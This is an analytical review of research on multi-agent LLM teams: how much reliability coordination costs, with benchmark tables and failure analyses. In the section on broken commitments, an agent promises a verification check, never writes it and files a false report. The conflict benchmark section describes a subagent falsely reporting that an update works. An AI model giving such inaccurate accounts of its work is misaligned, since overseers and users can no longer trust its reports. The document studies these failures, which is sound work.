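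Finding a failure mode in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and compared failed runs with successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%, which makes it more plausible that incorrect verification contributed to that model's failures.

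The six modes in the last row are a problem for all three explanations, because the agent had the rule and the relevant fact but didn't act on them. Khatua and colleagues found a similar problem, broken commitments, in about a third of the failed programming runs they read. The closest MAST mode is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions (*LumiMAS*, 2025). In one case, a programmer promised a check at certain lines and never delivered it. The pair had already agreed who would write it, so another convention would not have helped. Access to the code would have exposed the false report, and a harness could have refused it, but one of the agents would still have had to write the check.

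## How much reliability coordination costs

A single agent can also forget a check it planned to write, so a failed team run doesn't by itself show that coordination reduced reliability. To measure any loss, we have to compare the team with one agent on the same task. Supporters and critics of teams disagree about how large the loss is and whether it shrinks as models improve.

### The measure

The coordination cost is

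C = 1 − (team's success rate) / (single agent's success rate)

If a single agent succeeds 80% of the time and a team succeeds 60% of the time, C is 1 − 60/80 = 25%. A negative value means the team did better than the single agent.

The single agent must have all the information that the team's members have between them. Otherwise the team might do better simply because it has more information.

A fair comparison also gives the single agent as much compute as the team. Suppose five agents working together succeed 66% of the time. Their success rate is 10% higher than that of a single agent that succeeds 60% of the time with a fifth of their compute, but 12% lower than it would be for a single agent that succeeds 75% of the time with all of it. Liu, Kong and Pei make the same comparison in their model of voting teams. Larger teams usually use more compute. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets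 Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in teams that built applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a task has five parts, the work on each part is right 95% of the time, and one wrong part ruins the whole. The task succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Coordination doesn't cause these failures, because a single agent doing all five parts would fail just as often.

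If a different agent now handles each part, the five agents form ten pairs. If each pair independently miscoordinates 2% of the time, for example because the two agents assume different units, the success rate falls to 0.95⁵ · 0.98¹⁰ = 63%.

In general, let n be the number of parts and agents, p the chance that a part is right, and q the chance that a pair miscoordinates. There are m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

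P(success) = pⁿ · (1 − q)ᵐ

A single agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. Compared with that, coordination reduces the probability of success by a fraction 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. This fraction doesn't depend on p, so under these assumptions, making agents better at their own parts doesn't change the share lost to coordination.

| Parts and agents | Pairs | One agent | Team | Coordination cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
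| 2 | 1 | 90% | 88% | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 77% | 63% | 18% |
| 10 | 45 | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 190 | 36% | 0.8% | 98% |

Having fewer links makes the team much more reliable. If one of the ten agents coordinates the other nine, and those nine don't depend on each other, there are nine links instead of 45, and the team succeeds 50% of the time. But this works only if the task divides that way. Two agents whose parts must fit together still depend on each other even if the designer removes the message channel between them.

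Checking for miscoordination also improves reliability. If a check finds and fixes half of it, the ten fully linked agents succeed 38% of the time instead of 24%. CoAgent's notices are a check of this kind, and they kept teams close to serial correctness.

Correlated errors can help or hurt. If the 45 pairs always miscoordinate in the same runs, the team loses only 2% of its successes. But correlation makes checking less useful. If an agent makes a mistake 5% of the time and a reviewer misses one mistake in five, only 1% of the work is wrong after review. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and has the same blind spots, it may miss every mistake, leaving 5% of the work wrong.

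Multiplying success probabilities can underestimate reliability. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested agents on tasks with an average of about five required checks each. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check in about 14% of tasks, but it did so in 29%. All 15 models passed at least twice as many tasks as independence would predict. This may be partly because some tasks are harder than others, so failures cluster in them. On the longest tasks, failures were close to independent.

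### Teams of two to a hundred

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, directly measured how much coordination reduces reliability. They divided the data for a computing problem equally among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could solve it alone. The agents had up to 100 rounds to communicate, and everything they sent or wrote in one round became visible at the start of the next. Every agent then had to submit the answer to the whole problem. For comparison, a single agent received all the data and answered directly.

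The 30 tasks have three levels of difficulty, which depend on how much the agents must exchange:

- Aggregation: one agent can collect a result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number.
- Mesh: agents mainly need information from their neighbours, for example to compute a running total.
- Global shuffle: any agent may need information from any other, for example to sort a list.

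The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each cell gives the single agent's success rate, then the team's, with the coordination cost in brackets. A team's success rate is the share of its agents that submit the right answer.

| Agents | Aggregation | Mesh | Global shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97 → 82 (15%) | 90 → 62 (31%) | 80 → 41 (49%) |
| 10 | 77 → 51 (33%) | 73 → 22 (70%) | 60 → 9 (85%) |
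| 50 | 33 → 18 (46%) | 30 → 6 (80%) | 27 → 0 (100%) |
| 100 | 20 → 10 (50%) | 13 → 5 (62%) | 10 → 0 (100%) |

The single agent also does worse further down the table, because the total data grows with the size of the team. At 100 agents, both rates are so low that their ratio is unreliable. The single-agent figures appear to come from 30 trials, so 13% would be only four successes.

The loss for one pair was 15%, much higher than 2%, but losses grow more slowly with team size than they would if each pair added an independent loss. If the 15% loss applied independently to all 45 pairs in a team of ten, almost no aggregation task would succeed, whereas the actual loss was 33%. One reason the loss was smaller is that the measure counts each agent's answer separately, so a team gets partial credit when only some agents are right.

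The losses for small teams are also uncertain because the pairs in the table average 62% across the three levels, but elsewhere the paper gives an average of 34% for pairs of the same model. The lower figure would put the average loss for pairs at about 61% instead of 31%. The two sets of results are closer for 50 and 100 agents.

The tests didn't match compute either. The single agent answered at once, while the teams could exchange messages for many rounds. With equal compute, the single agent would probably have done better, and the measured loss in reliability from coordination would have been larger. The tests also don't cover problems too large for one agent. An agent's share of the data averaged about 300 tokens, so even a hundred shares would usually fit in one context of 128,000 tokens.

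### Gathering information and using it

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information but fail to integrate it. The agents often organized themselves sensibly. When a team had to find the largest number, for example, nearly all agents sent their results to agent 0 without being told to. In aggregation tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 teams scored 88% for partial correctness, but only 62% of their agents' answers were fully correct.

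An agent with a nearly correct answer may still lack a few pieces of data, however, so this gap doesn't prove that integration is the problem. The paper's own analysis of DeepSeek runs found these failures, which often occurred together:

| Failure | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| An agent submitted before it had heard from enough others | 37% |
| Agents submitted different answers | 30% |
| An agent had all the data but computed the wrong answer | 29% |

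The most common failure was to stop gathering information too soon. In one run, an agent submitted after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. Only the last row of the table is clearly a failure to integrate information.

The benchmark also compared direct messages, broadcasts and a shared file store. On its tasks, all three models did better with direct messages than with the store. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B did worse with broadcasts than with the store, while DeepSeek did best with broadcasts, so messages in general had no consistent advantage over the store.

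### Pairs that each see half of a puzzle

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different parts of a puzzle and let them discuss it for up to 50 exchanges. For comparison, one agent worked on the complete puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. In a control, one agent received both partial views and had to merge them, which helps to separate the effect of merging the views from the effect of coordinating with another agent.

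The table shows average scores for 11 models, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly correct answers.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

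Working in pairs reduced scores by 28% on average, from 15% for constraint puzzles to 44% for spatial ones. A single agent's scores fell by only 3% to 7% when it had to merge the two views. So the models could integrate the information when it was all in one context, and most of the loss appeared only when two agents had to integrate it through conversation.

Sun and colleagues trace the loss to four stages of a conversation:

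1. Grounding: every claim comes from something in one of the two views.
2. Querying: at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
3. Integration: before the decisive claim, an agent writes out the facts from both views together.
4. Re-derivation: the other agent works through the answer again before the pair submits it.

In one failure of grounding, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed the walls on a street map with rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned a route around walls that weren't there. In a failure of re-derivation, a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall on it, proposed a route through that wall, and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to notice the error.

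Two thirds of failed conversations lacked at least two of the four stages. But 13% had all four, so missing stages don't explain every failure.

### How much better prompts recover

Sun and colleagues tested whether the stages matter by adding one instruction for each stage to the prompt. Agents had to cite the source of every quantitative claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute their partner's answer before accepting it.

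Together, the instructions recovered 38% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 52%. Recovery fell to 10% without the instruction to recompute, but only to 36% without the instruction to combine the facts. The intervals overlap, but these estimates give little support to the idea that combining the facts is the main bottleneck.

The improvement may be smaller than 38% suggests. The main results show an average gain of 0.079 in the pairs' score, but an appendix shows a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, less than half as much. That starting score is also well below the average of about 0.62 for pairs across all 11 models, so the test probably used weaker models. Stronger ones may gain less from the same instructions.

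### Strong and weak partners

The paper also examines which agent loses reliability when the two differ in ability. It paired GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, with each of three stronger models, in both speaking orders. The table gives average scores.

| Stronger model | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4.1-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 to 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 to 0.732 |
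| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.802 | 0.718 to 0.728 |

Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352, so a mixed pair scored much closer to two strong agents than to two weak ones. Only the stronger agent did worse in the mixed pair than it would have with a copy of itself, while the weaker agent did much better.

Sun and colleagues also divide each pair's score using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member with its average contribution. With two members, the formula always puts both below their separate scores by the same amount, as the paper proves. For Sonnet and GPT-4.1-nano, that amount is about 0.245. The calculation therefore can't show that the stronger partner loses more.

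### Tasks that gained and tasks that lost

In the experiments so far, the agents had to cooperate because each lacked some of the information. In many real systems, a designer can choose between a team and a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two on six benchmarks with nine models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried four team structures:

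- Independent: agents work alone, and another component joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and combines their results.
- Decentralized: all agents discuss the task with one another.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

The table shows how two of these structures changed the success rate relative to a single agent. A change of −50% means that coordination reduced the success rate by 50%.

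| Benchmark | One agent's success | Independent | Centralized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

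Decentralized teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus and Workbench, with gains of 9% and 6%. The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%, but results varied greatly between tasks.

The recorded runs suggest why finance and crafting differed so much. For a financial question, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator could then combine their findings. A single agent searched one source after another and didn't get far enough. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team divided these steps among different agents, even though each step depended on the one before. The team used much of its budget on messages.

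Kim and colleagues capped total iterations at the same number for teams and single agents, so their study controls for compute better than the two before it. But they estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance, so the match wasn't exact. Some of the gain in finance may come from the extra tokens.

They also suggest a rule of thumb: once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to reduce performance. The table only roughly fits this rule. Decentralized teams gained on Workbench, where the single agent was well above the threshold, and centralized teams lost on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was below it. The regression behind the rule explains about 37% of the variation in held-out results. It is better at ranking structures and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, though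 these came from the same six benchmarks.

### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused in the recorded runs, not of how much more often the teams failed. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Across the six benchmarks, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%.

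Still, the number of links alone doesn't explain the ordering. Independent agents have no links with each other, so they should have the fewest pair failures, but they had the most extra work. Removing the links also removed the agents' chance to correct each other. An orchestrator restores some of that checking with few links. But the design of the independent teams also put them at a disadvantage, because nothing compared their outputs, and even a simple vote might have caught some errors.

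The amplification figures also didn't help predict success once the regression included the other measures of coordination, such as efficiency (p = 0.66). A designer who wants a reliable team therefore can't simply choose the structure with the lowest amplification. Centralized teams had the lowest figure and still lost half their successes on PlanCraft.

### Finishing the job after a conflict

Lai and colleagues' benchmark tests the newest models on 600 tasks involving conflicts between agents. In the paper's main example, a subagent relies on old data and reports that a software update is working, although current measurements show that it isn't. The agent under test must check the measurements, reject the report and undo the update. Many tasks also require closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing work to another agent.

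GPT-6 Astra passed 28.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2%. Across all 15 models, failure rates ranged from 83% to 97% for actions that had to fit a time window and from 58% to 72% for closing actions. Astra, for example, often stopped before releasing its locks or handing over its work, even though it had steps left.

Some kinds of task required agents to fix a conflict in some rounds and only investigate it in others. Agents passed 11.0% of the rounds that required a fix and 28.1% of the others. After adjusting for a control group, the difference was 18.2 percentage points, with borderline evidence (p = 0.052). Lai and colleagues conclude that agents find conflicts much more easily than they resolve them, but the instructions told the agents which claims conflicted, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed a conflict on their own.

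These failure rates don't measure how much reliability a team loses to coordination, because only one agent acts in each task and the others exist only as recorded messages and files. The tasks also have no version without a conflict, so we can't tell how often the same models would have failed on the work itself. But the results do show one way a team can lose reliability. An agent that keeps a lock after it has finished can block every other agent that needs it, even if its own work is right. A harness could prevent some of these failures by automatically releasing an agent's locks when the agent stops.

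### Whether stronger models lose less

The studies use different tasks, so a difference in results between an older and a newer study may come from the tasks rather than the models. Comparisons within each study are more informative.

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that stronger models lose less reliability when they coordinate. The weakest of the 11 models they tested lost about half their score when working in pairs. By the paper's figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 8%, scoring 0.945 alone and 0.869 with a copy of itself, and GPT-5 lost about 6%, falling from 0.994 to 0.932. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Sonnet or DeepSeek V4 Pro agents did slightly better than a single agent.

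The puzzles were easy for the strongest models, though, and the same models lost far more on harder work. In Khatua and colleagues' programming tasks, pairs of GPT-5 lost about 42% and pairs of Sonnet 4.5 about 45%, while pairs of the much weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B lost about 41%. The two studies differ in more than difficulty, because the programming pairs also had to work in separate copies of the code, but a small loss on puzzles clearly doesn't guarantee a small loss on other tasks.

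In Kim and colleagues' study, stronger models did better both alone and in teams, but a better single agent left less for a team to add. On the finance tasks, centralized teams improved the results of every model family:

| Family | One agent | Centralized team | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 28.0% | 74.0% | 164% |
| Anthropic | 28.0% | 63.6% | 127% |
| OpenAI | 46.5% | 79.0% | 70% |

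OpenAI's models performed best alone and gained the least from working with a partner. This is compatible with the puzzle results, because a stronger model can be better at sharing information with a partner and also need one less.

Silo-Bench can't establish whether coordination reduces some models' reliability more than others'. DeepSeek-V3.1 teams had an average success rate of 36.9%, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B teams and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B teams. But a model that succeeds more often in a team may also succeed more often alone, and Liu and colleagues' table of coordination costs covers only GPT-OSS-120B.

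There is even less evidence about the newest models. All nine models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison, and all but one of Sun and colleagues' eleven, date from 2025 or earlier. Lai and colleagues tested newer models and found that ability helped much more with some parts of a conflict than with others. Stronger models were 31 to 65 percentage points better than weaker ones at inspecting and citing the evidence that exposes a false report, but the best and worst models differed by only 14 points on closing actions.

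Progress between recent versions was also modest. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 22.8% of the tasks and Opus 5 passed 25.2%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24.5% and GPT-6 Astra 28.7%, but Astra averaged 26 steps, above the usual limit of 20. Some models do much better with a higher limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 12.8% to 29.2% when its limit was raised from 20 steps to 40, a larger gain than any of these new versions brought.
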